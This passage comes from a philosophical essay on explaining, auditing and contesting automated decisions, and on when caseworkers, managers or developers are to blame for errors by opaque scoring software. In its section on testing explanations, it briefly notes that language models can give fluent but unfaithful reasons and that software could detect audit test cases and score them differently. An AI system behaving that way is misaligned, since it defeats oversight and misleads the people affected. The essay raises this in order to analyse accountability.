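According to this explanation, the man's move and his earnings each added 0.30 to his score. This is misleading, although it sounds reasonable. A woman who has moved and has regular earnings would wrongly conclude that the move counts against her. The man would conclude that his score would have been 0.30 lower without the move, when it would have been 0.60 lower. The simple model also puts his claim at 0.67, below the agency's threshold of 0.80, so it doesn't explain why his payment was stopped.

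Giving more weight to claims like the man's would bring the 0.67 closer to 0.82 but cause larger errors elsewhere. An extra term for people who have both features would fix this example completely, but a neural network may contain interactions among hundreds of entries. Peters quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. She prefers models that people can understand without a second program to explain them.

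An explanation can also list the wrong factors. According to Peters, developers of these systems stress that the features that caused a decision typically have no direct connection to the ones in the justification. Suppose irregular earnings are common in the man's postcode, and the explaining program uses real claims but omits postcodes. It will then attribute the postcode's effect to the earnings, because the two tend to occur together.

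### Testing an explanation

Peters holds that people cannot check the accuracy of such explanations because the original model's processing is opaque to them. This is too pessimistic if an inspector can query the model. An explanation implies predictions about how the model will decide other claims, and she can test those predictions even though she can't follow the computation.

To check the letter about the man's earnings, she can start as Caputo recommends, by looking for the cited evidence in the record and comparing the stated grounds with the system's behaviour in similar cases. She would first see whether the employer's records are in the file, then correct the earnings in a copy of the claim and run it again. If the score stays at 0.82, the mismatch did not make the difference, though it might have been enough by itself to raise suspicion if the man had lived elsewhere. She can test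 this by adding the same mismatch to claims from other postcodes. She should also change some entries that the letter leaves out, because that would reveal the role of the postcode.

These checks are not conclusive. A language model may give different answers to the same claim, so she has to repeat every run. An explanation that holds for fifty similar claims may fail for the next. A provider could also write software that detects artificial claims and scores them differently, much as carmakers did with the emissions test.

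Language models need this kind of testing more than most systems do, because they can produce fluent reasons whether or not the reasons are true. Good results on other tasks are no substitute, since *Lie to Me* suggests that a model's faithfulness varies with the task. Caputo adds that hallucination rates have been falling steadily and should be compared with how often human officials say something incorrect, which he suspects is more often than people expect. That comparison is fair for an agency choosing between software and staff, but it is less useful to the man, who needs to know whether the reasons in his own letter are true.

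### Auditability, reviewability and contestability

*Auditability* adds an independent assessor and a standard to assess against. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define it as the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be evaluated systematically and independently against standards set beforehand. They note that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, although both help. An inspector may only want to know what effect postcodes have, whereas an auditor has to report whether that effect is within the permitted limit.

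Verma and colleagues list the lack of standard tools and metrics and poor documentation among the obstacles to auditing AI. Developers in a fast-moving industry often regard documentation as optional and a waste of time. Companies can audit their own systems, but they rarely share the results with outsiders, who tend not to find such audits credible.

*Reviewability* adds records of the whole decision process. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, take the idea from English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that begins before anyone decides and extends to the consequences. They want organisations to record how they commission a system, choose its training data and test it, and to keep records of individual decisions and any later investigation. They argue that research on explanation has focused too much on the model, when many problems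 start elsewhere.

For example, the provider may have sold the fraud software to help staff choose which files to open first, and a manager may later have decided to stop payments on the score alone. The scores and explanations would stay the same, and no test of the model would reveal the manager's mistake. A reviewer could find it only if the manager had recorded the decision. Cobbe and colleagues call it *unwitting opacity* when people don't think to keep such records, perhaps because they don't know anyone will need them. But Cobbe and colleagues don't want organisations to record everything. Too much information can bury what matters, and some organisations bury it deliberately. Incomplete records can also lead a reviewer to look for the problem in the wrong place.

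*Contestability* adds the power to challenge a decision and get it changed. Pamuk describes a case in which people had very little such power. In March 2025, the US Secretary of State announced a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Officials first justified the decisions with a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned a check of criminal records. This gave the students an explanation of sorts, but officials showed them no evidence, so they had nothing to dispute.

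Pamuk also criticises *counterfactual explanations*, which describe what would have had to be different for a person to get another result. An applicant might learn that she would have received a residence permit with more money in the bank. This is useful to her, but it doesn't show how the model reached its decision, and she can only follow or ignore the advice, not examine it. The problem is worse when ignoring the advice would have serious consequences. If parents learned from a child-protection system that they must give up alcohol or move house to keep their child, they would have little choice, even if the advice made no sense to them.

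She proposes that governments justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards set through politics. The benefits agency would then have to defend a threshold that, in a test, caught 40 frauds and flagged 100 honest people. Claimants could together dispute whether that threshold is justified, a question that a letter about one man's earnings would not have covered.

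### Do human decision-makers meet the standard?

If a human official had stopped the man's payment without any software, he could not have looked inside her brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think this should affect what people demand of machines. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their reasoning roughly as follows:

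1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to complain that opaque AI systems should be more transparent.
3. Therefore the complaint is a mistake.

Much evidence suggests that people don't know why they decide as they do. Peters recounts an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who showed participants two photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to justify their choice. Most did not notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Zerilli and colleagues add that human credit checkers respond to an applicant's clothes and grooming, and that appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that another research team suspects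 people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

Zerilli and colleagues want machines to give the kind of explanations that people give each other. They describe this kind using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires instead of by its mechanism. For example, we can explain that Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. In the same way, an insurer's software could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had driven less at night. They argue that demanding a view of the system's "innards" sets the bar higher than is necessary or helpful.

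This argument has less force against inspectability than it seems to, because an auditor can run a thousand old claims through the software, or change a postcode, without examining its internal workings. Zerilli and colleagues themselves want independent performance reviews of both people and machines wherever the stakes are high. Someone could accept their whole argument and still insist that the agency let auditors query its software.

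Peters disputes premise 1. He accepts that people are frequently mistaken about their reasons, but argues that they can still be more transparent than a machine, because a person who gives a reason often commits herself to it. A caseworker who tells the man that she stopped his payment because his earnings didn't match will tend to treat the next mismatch the same way, partly because her colleagues now expect it. Even if her reason poorly described what happened in her head, it becomes a better guide to what she will do. A LIME explanation doesn't change how the fraud model will score the next claim. People who are used to human reasons may therefore trust the machine's reasons too much.

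Peters claims only that this makes people more transparent in some cases, and that limited claim seems right. How much a reason binds a caseworker depends on how specific it is and whether anyone remembers it. If she has a minute for each file and types "suspicious pattern" every time, she has committed herself to very little. Language models complicate the contrast a little, because a model that writes its reasons before its answer may be influenced by them. But unless someone builds in a memory, the reasons it gives one claimant don't affect how it treats the next.

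Hill disputes premise 2 but not premise 1. He argues that humans and AI systems may be equally opaque, but what matters is what their opaque processes are likely to do. Human processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for different purposes. Human prejudice will continue to produce discrimination in familiar ways, while an AI system may discriminate, and hide it, in new ways. This would be harder to notice if the system could also give plausible reasons, as humans do.

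Hill asserts that human decision processes are more stable, uniform and safe than those of AI systems, but he doesn't measure this, and "safe" is too strong a word. His argument also helps the agency, because he allows that the difference could disappear if an AI system changed slowly and people had observed it for a long time. A simple fraud model that has stayed the same for ten years, under regular audit, might therefore deserve less suspicion than a new one. For a new model, his worry is mainly a reason to test for unfamiliar errors, because plausible reasons might conceal them.

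Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard for certain situations. One is a malfunction caused by a technical detail, which people can understand only if they know how the system works. Suppose the fraud software reads 3 April as 4 March, so that the man's employment dates seem to contradict his employer's. A letter telling him that the dates did not match would accurately report the model's grounds, but nobody would find the fault by reading it. An engineer would have to examine how the software processes dates. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention in passing another possible reason for treating humans differently: humans have a right to privacy and machines do not.

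Caputo argues from an advantage of machines, whereas these replies point to their dangers or defects. When a claims examiner turns down a disability application, nobody can verify that her stated reasons were the real ones, and she may not know herself. Administrative law therefore makes officials document their reasoning, but this holds them to account only for what they say they did. AI systems, he writes, are "mechanistically inspectable in ways that human brains are not", because researchers can partly trace the computation inside a network. An overseer might one day be able to see whether a system considered a public comment or only claimed to.

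Zerilli and colleagues thought that holding machines to a stricter standard than people would probably be justified where machines could do significantly better, but they knew of nobody who had claimed that machines could be significantly more transparent. Caputo now argues that they can, though he concedes that interpretability research is still young. In practice, the advantage so far comes more from testing a network than from reading its internals. An auditor can run a fraud model on the same claim a hundred times with one entry changed, but she can't do that with a caseworker, who would remember the claim and get tired.

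### What a provider can keep secret by explaining

Preferring explanation to disclosure also suits anyone with something to hide. Programs that produce explanations often need only the model's outputs, so a provider can explain every decision and still keep its code, data and model secret. Pamuk notes that this gives anyone who accepts the usual arguments for secrecy a reason to favour counterfactual explanations. The objection is that once explanations are accepted as transparency, agencies and providers have little reason to disclose anything else. Every claimant might then have a letter explaining the decision, while the journalists and researchers who could have discovered the 30% error rate for group A would lack the information they needed.

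The organisation that gives the explanation usually also controls its content. Several counterfactuals about the man's claim may be true. Suppose the agency would have paid him if he had not moved, and would also have paid him if he had lived in a different postcode. An agency that fears a discrimination case would rather tell him about the move, and he could not know that it had left out the postcode. For this reason Pamuk argues that whoever selects the counterfactuals gains power over the people who receive them.

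This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that giving reasons is enough. A claimant can ask a human official follow-up questions and watch her struggle to answer them, but when a machine decides, he often gets only a letter. If an auditor can query the model, the agency still chooses which explanation to send, but the auditor may discover that the model used the postcode. None of this shows that providers must publish everything. Courts could order a company to disclose details of its model in confidence to the court and, where appropriate, to the challenger's experts, as Caputo suggests.

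## Is being able to inspect a decision enough to make someone responsible for it?

Suppose the benefits agency gives its caseworkers a tool for copying a claim, changing one entry and getting a new score. The caseworker could have changed the man's postcode and seen his score drop from 0.82 to 0.61, well below the threshold for stopping a payment, but she stopped his payment without trying this. Having a tool that could have revealed the mistake may not be enough to make it her fault.

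"Responsible" means blameworthy here. She owes the man an explanation in any case, with or without the tool.

### The case for yes

Spelled out, the tempting thought runs as follows:

1. Ignorance is no excuse if the person could have avoided it.
2. A person who can inspect a decision can avoid being ignorant of its errors.
3. Therefore a person who could have inspected a mistaken decision, and relied on it anyway, cannot offer ignorance of the mistake as an excuse.
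4. Such a person has no other excuse for the harm.
5. Therefore anyone who could have inspected a mistaken decision, and relied on it anyway, is to blame for the harm.

This argument is a reconstruction with no obvious author, and people who write about AI and responsibility tend to defend narrower claims. It is still worth examining because, if it were sound, an agency could shift the blame for its software's errors to its staff by giving them all access to inspect the software's decisions.

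The argument also fits how people judge ordinary carelessness. Rudy's *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* discusses an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, in which a surgeon orders type B blood for a patient whose blood is type A. She has his type wrong only because she didn't double-check his chart just before the operation, as standard practice requires. Rudy expects most people to blame her unless she has a compelling excuse, such as extreme fatigue. Replying that checking the chart had never crossed her mind would not help her.

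The argument likens a caseworker who didn't run a query to a surgeon who didn't read a chart, but it omits other reasons to blame the surgeon. Her profession requires her to read the chart, and she knows how. Reading it takes a moment, it gives the right blood type, and she can stop the transfusion. Perhaps none of this is true of the caseworker.

### When is ignorance a person's own fault?

Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, see little disagreement that a factual mistake excuses someone who is not to blame for making it. The hard question is when a person is to blame for a mistake. According to premise 1, they are to blame if they could have avoided it.

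That is too harsh. We can see why by changing an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). In the original, John works at a fitness centre. He presses a button on the wall, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. When the centre hired John, it gave him a booklet about the equipment, which he threw away unread. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a *benighting act*, an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant that something they do later is wrong. Now suppose John is a visitor looking for the light. He could also have avoided his ignorance, by asking at the desk for the booklet, but it is hard to see why he should have, since he didn't have an employee's duty to learn about the equipment.

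Many philosophers think people have no direct control over their beliefs. John can't just decide to believe the button starts a treadmill. They argue that if he is to blame for his false belief, it must be because of something else he did or failed to do. The encyclopedia lists four requirements for this earlier conduct: he must have had direct control over it, it must have caused his ignorance, it must have been wrong, and he must be to blame for it.

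The last requirement causes a problem, because John may not have known that throwing the booklet away was wrong. *Volitionists*, including the philosophers Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, hold that this ignorance also excuses him unless he was to blame for it, and they apply the same test to whatever earlier act or omission left him ignorant. On their view, he is to blame only if at some point he knew that he was neglecting a duty to inform himself and did so anyway. Acting against one's own considered judgement in this way is called *akrasia*, and Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act".

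Rosen accepts that this makes blame very rare. If he is right, giving caseworkers a query tool will seldom make them blameworthy. A caseworker is to blame if she thinks, "I ought to run this again", foresees that she may miss a mistake, and goes to lunch anyway. If she never thinks of the tool, she is not to blame unless she earlier knowingly did something that led to her forgetting it. An agency could then protect its staff from blame by never reminding them that the tool exists. According to the encyclopedia, several philosophers similarly object that people could shield themselves from blame by not thinking about whether their actions are wrong.

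Rudy ties control to a person's capacities. A caseworker who was capable of remembering the tool could have been in control of her ignorance even though she never thought of it. Rudy rejects the volitionists' view that a person is directly in control only of what she does intentionally and with full awareness of its moral significance. On that view, nobody could ever be in direct control of failing to notice something, because people don't notice or remember things intentionally. Rudy admits that he has no conclusive argument against the volitionists. He is writing for people who want to keep most of their ordinary judgements of blame but worry that ignorance is too common to allow it.

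Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes another rival to volitionism, *attributionism*, according to which people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. For example, two caseworkers might both forget the tool, one because she assumes that most claimants are cheats and doesn't much care what happens to them, the other because she has just heard that her daughter is in hospital. An attributionist would blame the first and excuse the second, whereas a volitionist would excuse each of them unless she had knowingly neglected a duty.

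The volitionists seem too lenient, but rejecting premise 1 doesn't require settling the dispute, because neither side nor Rudy would blame a person merely because information was available. Volitionists require a knowing breach of duty, and attributionists require a lack of concern. Rudy, who comes closest to ordinary judgements, still thinks that a restricted version of the link between culpable ignorance and a failed duty is plausible. Rudy adds that even culpable ignorance may excuse to some degree, since it is always worse to do wrong knowingly.

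### Six conditions to add

Premise 1 is not the only weak point. Premise 2 assumes that whoever can inspect a decision will find what is wrong with it, and premise 4 assumes that whoever finds the error can do something about it. To repair the argument, one would have to say that a relying person is to blame for a mistaken decision if

1. she had access to the system or the records herself,
2. she was competent to inspect them,
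3. she had time to do so,
4. the inspection would have revealed this particular error,
5. she had a duty to inspect this decision, and
6. she had the authority to act on what she found.

This list is a reconstruction, mostly from the requirements for culpable ignorance, and no single author gives it. Access, competence and time together give her control over whether she inspects. The fourth condition is that her failure to inspect caused her ignorance, and the fifth is that this failure was wrong. Authority comes from applying the control condition to the stopped payment itself.

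A hypothetical caseworker meets all six conditions. She has the tool, has taken a course on it, and has half an hour to use it. Changing the postcode would have revealed the problem. The agency's manual tells staff to rerun a claim before they stop a payment, and lets them overrule the score. She remembers all this and knows that she might miss a mistake, but she wants to go home, so she stops the payment without rerunning the claim. She is to blame for the man's loss on any of the views above, including the volitionists'. If she had forgotten the manual, volitionists would want to know why before blaming her, so the six conditions are enough only for someone who rejects volitionism. The conditions also don't rule out general excuses such as illness or threats.

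Now suppose that only head office has the tool, so the decision is still inspectable, but not by her. Not having the tool hardly excuses her if she could have phoned head office and had a new score in five minutes. It does excuse her if every request takes three weeks and the agency doesn't let her keep paying the man in the meantime.

Competence is less clear-cut. A caseworker without training might change the man's stated income, see the score stay at 0.82 and conclude that the score is sound. She has inspected the decision honestly but badly. But she may be untrained because she signed in for the course and then went shopping, knowing that she would need the tool. Skipping the course was a benighting act, an earlier choice that left her ignorant, and she may be to blame for today's mistake because of it.

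### Two hundred claims a day

Time is the easiest condition to put numbers on. Suppose she has 200 claims to get through in an eight-hour day, or 2.4 minutes each. If a proper inspection takes 20 minutes, she can inspect 24 claims a day, or 12% of them, and only by ignoring the other 176. If each claim she doesn't inspect still takes one minute, she can inspect 14.

She could do better by inspecting only claims the software flags. In the auditor's test, it flagged 140 of 1,000 claims. At that rate she would get about 28 flags a day and have time to inspect 14, about half of them, so lack of time excuses her for some wrongly stopped payments but not all. If she inspects none, she is at fault for skipping the 14 inspections she had time for, but nobody can say whether they would have included the man's claim. It seems fair to blame her for the neglect, but much less fair to blame her for his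 loss in particular.

Inspecting all 28 flagged claims would take 560 minutes, and her day has 480. If the agency's manual requires an inspection before every stopped payment, the agency has given her a duty she can't carry out, and whoever set the number of claims is more responsible than she is. A manager who set it may also have an excuse, for example if the provider said that an inspection takes two minutes. The same conditions then apply to the manager, who could have checked that figure by timing an inspection.

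### An inspection that finds nothing

Suppose she has plenty of time but doesn't bother to inspect, and the man's score is above the threshold only because a clerk entered his earnings wrongly. Changing his postcode would have left the score at 0.82. The surgeon would be in the same position if somebody had written the wrong blood type on the chart. Each of them was careless, but the carelessness didn't cause the harm, because looking would have made no difference.

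Many errors in automated systems can't be found by looking at one case at a time. The gap between groups A and B, for example, showed up only in the auditor's test, so a caseworker could not have found it by inspecting the man's claim, however carefully.

However, the caseworker may not need to find the particular fault. Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be to blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman thinks that for John to be to blame for Mary's broken arm, he must have believed that she might break it. Others think he need only have believed that somebody might get hurt. On this less demanding view, a caseworker who has seen the results of the auditor's test already knows enough. She knows that if she stops payments on the score alone, she will cut off many honest people,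 although she can't tell which. She could be to blame for that practice even where an inspection would have found nothing.

### Whose job is it to look?

Suppose a specialist unit has the job of rerunning every flagged claim and marking it as checked. The caseworker has the tool and the time to inspect the claims herself, but she may rely on the mark, because organisations could not function if everybody repeated everybody else's checks. She loses this excuse if everyone in the office knows that the unit marks claims without opening them.

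A duty to inspect can exist even when no rule requires inspection. One rough test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L (B < P × L). Suppose an inspection takes 20 minutes of a caseworker's time, which costs the agency £10, and wrongly stopping a payment costs a claimant £300. In the auditor's test, 71% of flagged claimants were honest. If inspections catch one in five wrong flags, the expected saving per inspection is 0.71 × 0.2 × £300, or about £43, so the agency ought to inspect the claim. If they caught only one in fifty, the saving would be about £4, and the duty would be hard to defend on this basis.

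The numbers are invented, and the test counts a pound lost by a claimant who can't pay his rent the same as a pound saved by the agency. But it shows why being able to inspect a decision doesn't automatically create a duty to inspect it. Whether the caseworker ought to look depends on how often looking helps and on what is at stake for the claimant. The test also doesn't settle who has the duty. An agency might owe claimants an inspection that no individual caseworker has time to do.

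### Knowing without being able to act

Finally, suppose she does inspect the claim. She changes the postcode, sees 0.61 and asks her manager to let the payment through. The manager refuses, and the software stops it automatically. She is no longer ignorant of the mistake, but she is not to blame for the stopped payment. If being able to inspect a claim were enough to make someone blameworthy, it would be odd for her to escape blame after inspecting it and finding the error.

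She still has some obligations. She can record what she found, tell the man how to appeal, or take the matter to an auditor. If she does none of these, she may be to blame for her silence, which is different from being to blame for the decision.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, discuss how people in the caseworker's position can become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they could not control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Schmitz and Bryson distinguish these people from properly responsible officials, who can be punished but also have room to decide. Giving a caseworker a query tool without the power to overrule the score could make blaming her seem more justified, because the agency can now point out that she had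 every opportunity to check.

### What an explanation would do for Herbert

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the most developed argument connecting knowledge of a system's workings to blame. In its example, a hiring system recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, because it is biased against Black female applicants. Herbert, a human resources manager, follows the recommendation. He has good reason to believe that the system is free of such bias, because a trustworthy body has accredited it.

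Baum and colleagues think people are responsible for an action only under descriptions they were in a position to know. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible only for the rejection. The caseworker without a query tool is responsible for stopping a payment, but perhaps not for penalising a man because of where he lives.

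Baum and colleagues want somebody to be responsible in such cases. They argue that people who can expect blame will take more care, and they also appeal to justice. They compare April with Berta, who suffered in a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, and there is nothing wrong with that. But April was harmed by a system that many people helped to set up, and she can reasonably want one of them to admit the wrong and make amends.

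Baum and colleagues give several reasons why the developers may not be to blame. So many people contribute to a system that it is often unclear who did wrong, if anyone. A thoroughly tested system can still go wrong when a case combines unusual features in a way its developers may have been unable to foresee. The system might also be the least biased one anybody could have built, in which case the developers did nothing wrong by building it. Baum and colleagues conclude that a human should often make the final decision, and that this person needs an explanation of the system's recommendation. With an explanation, Herbert might learn that April's hobbies, postcode and university counted heavily against her. He might notice that the university is historically Black, and then check whether the system gives similar scores to otherwise similar candidates.

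That last step is an inspection. The explanation prompts it, and without the means to carry it out Herbert would have only a suspicion.

### When Herbert and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues give a more detailed version of the case. Herbert has read the top ten applications and puts April among the best three because she has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale and a useful foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three and doesn't explain why. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so he has to consider whether the system is biased or has a bug, or whether its ranking reflects something he missed, for example that applicants with this combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs.

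He can't tell which is true. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her, and that he can't properly steer it towards any goal. Even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring a bad candidate, he wouldn't know how. They argue that this creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a human to supervise an unexplained recommendation. If the human already agrees with the system, or has conclusive reasons of his own, the recommendation is pointless. If he disagrees with the system and his reasons are not conclusive, he lacks the knowledge he needs to be responsible.

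The charge that Herbert's choice is arbitrary goes too far. Suppose he knows that the system turned out to be right in three out of four past disagreements. He then has a reason to defer to it even though he can't say what is wrong with April, just as the radiologist had a reason to trust a diagnostic system with a better record than his own. But he can't tell from a good record whether this rejection is discriminatory, so the argument about descriptions, which is the better of the two, still holds.

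Baum and colleagues argue that an explanation helps most if it gives the system's reasons roughly as a human colleague would. It should identify which facts counted for or against April, how much each counted, and whether any of them changed how much another counted. Herbert can then see whether he and the system disagree about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or about how much the facts should count.

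In Baum and colleagues' most elaborate example, April's mother paid Yale to admit her, and both Herbert and the system know this. The system no longer treats the degree as a reason to hire April, and it counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees that the degree is now worthless but counts the bribe in her favor, because it shows that her family is rich and well connected. If the system explained only that it would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale, Herbert couldn't tell whether the bribe had merely cancelled the value of the degree, which he accepts, or had also counted against her, which he doesn't. If he has the full reasons when he decides, Baum and colleagues hold him responsible.

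Baum and colleagues write that in many disagreements where Herbert's reasons are inconclusive, he can bear direct responsibility "just in case" he has a suitable explanation. Philosophers use this phrase to mean "if and only if", so in these cases having a suitable explanation is enough for him to be able to bear direct responsibility. But the example already meets most of the other conditions for responsibility. Herbert is an experienced recruiter with three or four strong candidates to consider and the final say over whom to hire. If he had 200 applications a day and a superior who punished disagreement, the same explanation would do much less to make him responsible.

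The explanations can also be wrong. Baum and colleagues require them to cite information that the system actually used. But for neural networks they suggest approximating the system with a simpler model, as LIME does, and this can identify the wrong factors. If Herbert read that April's lack of experience was decisive when her postcode was, he would be in a worse position to know that he was discriminating than if he had no explanation. He would need to test the explanation with the query tool, which again depends on whether he has the time and skill to use it.

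### The tracing condition

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio is more sceptical about explanations. He says explainability "is neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for dealing with responsibility gaps (quoted in Kozlovski 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*). He values it as one part of a larger strategy, but worries about relying on a technical solution.

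Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed a theory of *meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. They thought it was not enough to require that a human always be present, because a person can be present without being able to influence anything. Their theory has two conditions. The *tracking condition* is that the system, which includes the software and the people and institutions around it, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The *tracing condition* is that at least one human understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

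Kozlovski illustrates tracing with the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed in 2018 by a self-driving Uber test car with a human test driver on board. Uber could not have satisfied the tracing condition simply by naming the driver as the responsible person. That person also needs the right physical and mental training, and technology that makes it feasible to act. These requirements cover competence and authority, and probably time, since nobody can act on a warning that comes too late.

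Advocates of the theory deliberately leave open what "understanding" involves. Depending on the setting, a person may only need to know how the system usually behaves, or may need expert knowledge of its inner workings. Someone could therefore satisfy the tracing condition for a system that nobody can explain, if its behaviour were predictable enough. Baum and colleagues think their proposal may be one way to achieve meaningful human control, but they are less optimistic than Santoni de Sio about making anyone responsible for a fully autonomous system.

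The requirement that people appreciate their own responsibility matches none of the six conditions, and it is doubtful as a condition on blame. A caseworker might sincerely believe that the software makes the decisions and she just presses the button. If that belief always excused her, people could escape blame by seeing their own role as minor. Volitionism has a similar problem. The requirement makes better sense as advice for designers and managers. An agency that never tells its caseworkers that the decision is theirs should expect them not to inspect it.

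Kozlovski raises a further difficulty, which remains even if Herbert has every explanation he could want. Reasons often don't show either that one option is better or that the two are exactly equal. Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose April is more inventive and another candidate, Abigail, is more dependable. Herbert could find out how the system weighed these qualities and still have no basis for calling that weighting mistaken. Kozlovski argues that such cases are a problem for both tracking and tracing.

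They also limit what Baum and colleagues can promise, because learning the system's reasons will not always resolve the disagreement. Herbert may still be responsible for his choice even then. If he understands that the reasons leave the matter open and prefers Abigail anyway, the choice seems more clearly his than if the reasons had settled it. But he is not responsible for overlooking an error, because there was none.

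### Verification in a government office

Schmitz and Bryson state that a person's understanding of an AI system doesn't by itself make that person responsible for what it does. They say this about the second of three rules they propose for public agencies introducing AI. Agencies should keep clear and just lines of human accountability, ensure that people can verify the systems' outputs, and use AI only where it doesn't undermine the faithful execution of the law or the long-term stability of public institutions. Verification only makes the outputs eligible for a scheme that assigns responsibility to people, and the agency still has to design that scheme.

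Schmitz and Bryson recommend *functional evaluation*, which means checking from a system's inputs and outputs whether it is doing its job. They don't expect officials to understand neural networks, but if an AI system marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read the documents and see whether it marked the right ones. Schmitz and Bryson think this kind of check is always feasible in a bureaucracy, as long as humans can still read the laws and outcomes.

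This is too optimistic for the fraud software. An official can see whether two documents disagree, but she can't see whether a claimant is lying, which is why the agency bought the software. The auditor's test can show how often the software is wrong, but neither the test nor the query tool proves that this man is honest. Functional evaluation may therefore make the head of the fraud department responsible for using software with a high error rate, but the caseworker still can't verify the output she acts on.

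Schmitz and Bryson's account of bureaucracy also gives a reason why a caseworker might escape blame even if she meets most of the conditions. They describe a bargain, going back to the sociologist Max Weber, in which officials set aside some of their own judgement and carry out instructions as if they agreed with them. In return, officials bear little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules, because responsibility passes up to elected politicians. If the agency's rule is to stop every payment that scores above 0.80, a caseworker who follows it can say that the trade-off between catching fraud and cutting off honest people was not hers to make.

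The bargain protects her only up to a point, because Schmitz and Bryson also want officials to be independent enough to question instructions and blow the whistle. A caseworker can reasonably appeal to the rule if she has never opened the query tool and nobody asked her to, but not if she has repeatedly seen scores fall when she changed the postcode and has said nothing about it for a year.

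## Can someone be responsible for relying on a system that cannot be inspected?

Suppose the caseworker has no query tool. The provider sells the fraud software as a sealed product, the model inside is a neural network that nobody can read, and the contract forbids the agency to run test claims. The caseworker sees a score of 0.82 and stops the payment, but the claim turns out to be honest. If nobody can be responsible for relying on software they can't inspect, she has a complete excuse, and so does everyone else at the agency. An agency could then protect all its staff from blame by buying software that nobody can inspect.

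Several philosophers think that people can be responsible for relying on a system that cannot be inspected. They give different reasons, which imply that different people are responsible, and in different senses.

### Somebody chose the software

Even if nobody could have predicted a particular mistake, somebody decided to use a system that was bound to make some. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call this the most obvious reply to Matthias and credit it to the philosophers Himmelreich and Johnson. The system was "predictably unpredictable", and the people who deployed it could have done without it.

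The head of the fraud department can know that the software will flag some honest claimants, even though she can't know which ones. If its error rates are like those in the auditor's test, it will flag about 10,000 honest people in a year with 100,000 claims. She accepted that risk on their behalf when she bought the software.

A manager who chooses to rely on unpredictable software is answerable for that choice. The usual objection is that refusing to use such systems would be a mistake once they are useful and, on average, safer than the alternatives. Without the software, her staff might cut off even more honest people. That would be a good reason for her choice, but she would still be answerable for it. She is blameworthy only if she chose badly, for instance because she never asked about error rates.

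Her choice has little bearing on the caseworker's responsibility, because the caseworker didn't buy the software. The caseworker chose only to follow it on one claim, and she had little choice even in that if the manual required her to stop every payment with a score above 0.80.

### What the developers could foresee

The provider's developers chose to build and sell the model. Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) ask in *Mele’s Digital Zygote* whether developers are to blame for what their neural networks do. In one of their examples, a spam filter catches an email reporting that a child has tested positive for HIV. The parents never see the email, so the child gets no treatment and dies.

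The natural charge against the developers is negligence, which requires that they could have foreseen the mistake. Søgaard and Stamatiou argue that nobody can separate the foreseeable predictions of a neural network from the unforeseeable ones. Training starts from random numbers, adjusts them on randomly chosen batches of data, and ends at one of what may be billions of possible solutions, usually not the best one. The network is then applied to new data that keep changing. Good industry standards can lower the risk of harm but can't remove it. Another argument for blaming developers is that they profit when the network is right, so they should also be responsible when it is wrong, but this would apply to every prediction. Søgaard and Stamatiou conclude that developers seem to be responsible either for everything their network does or for nothing.

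This dilemma depends on what "foreseeable" means. Søgaard and Stamatiou call an event foreseeable if most people would give it a high probability. The fraud model flags about one honest claimant in ten, so by this definition nobody could have foreseen that it would flag this man. But if its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of 100 honest claims is less than one in 60,000. A developer who has tested the model can therefore foresee with near certainty that it will harm some honest claimants.

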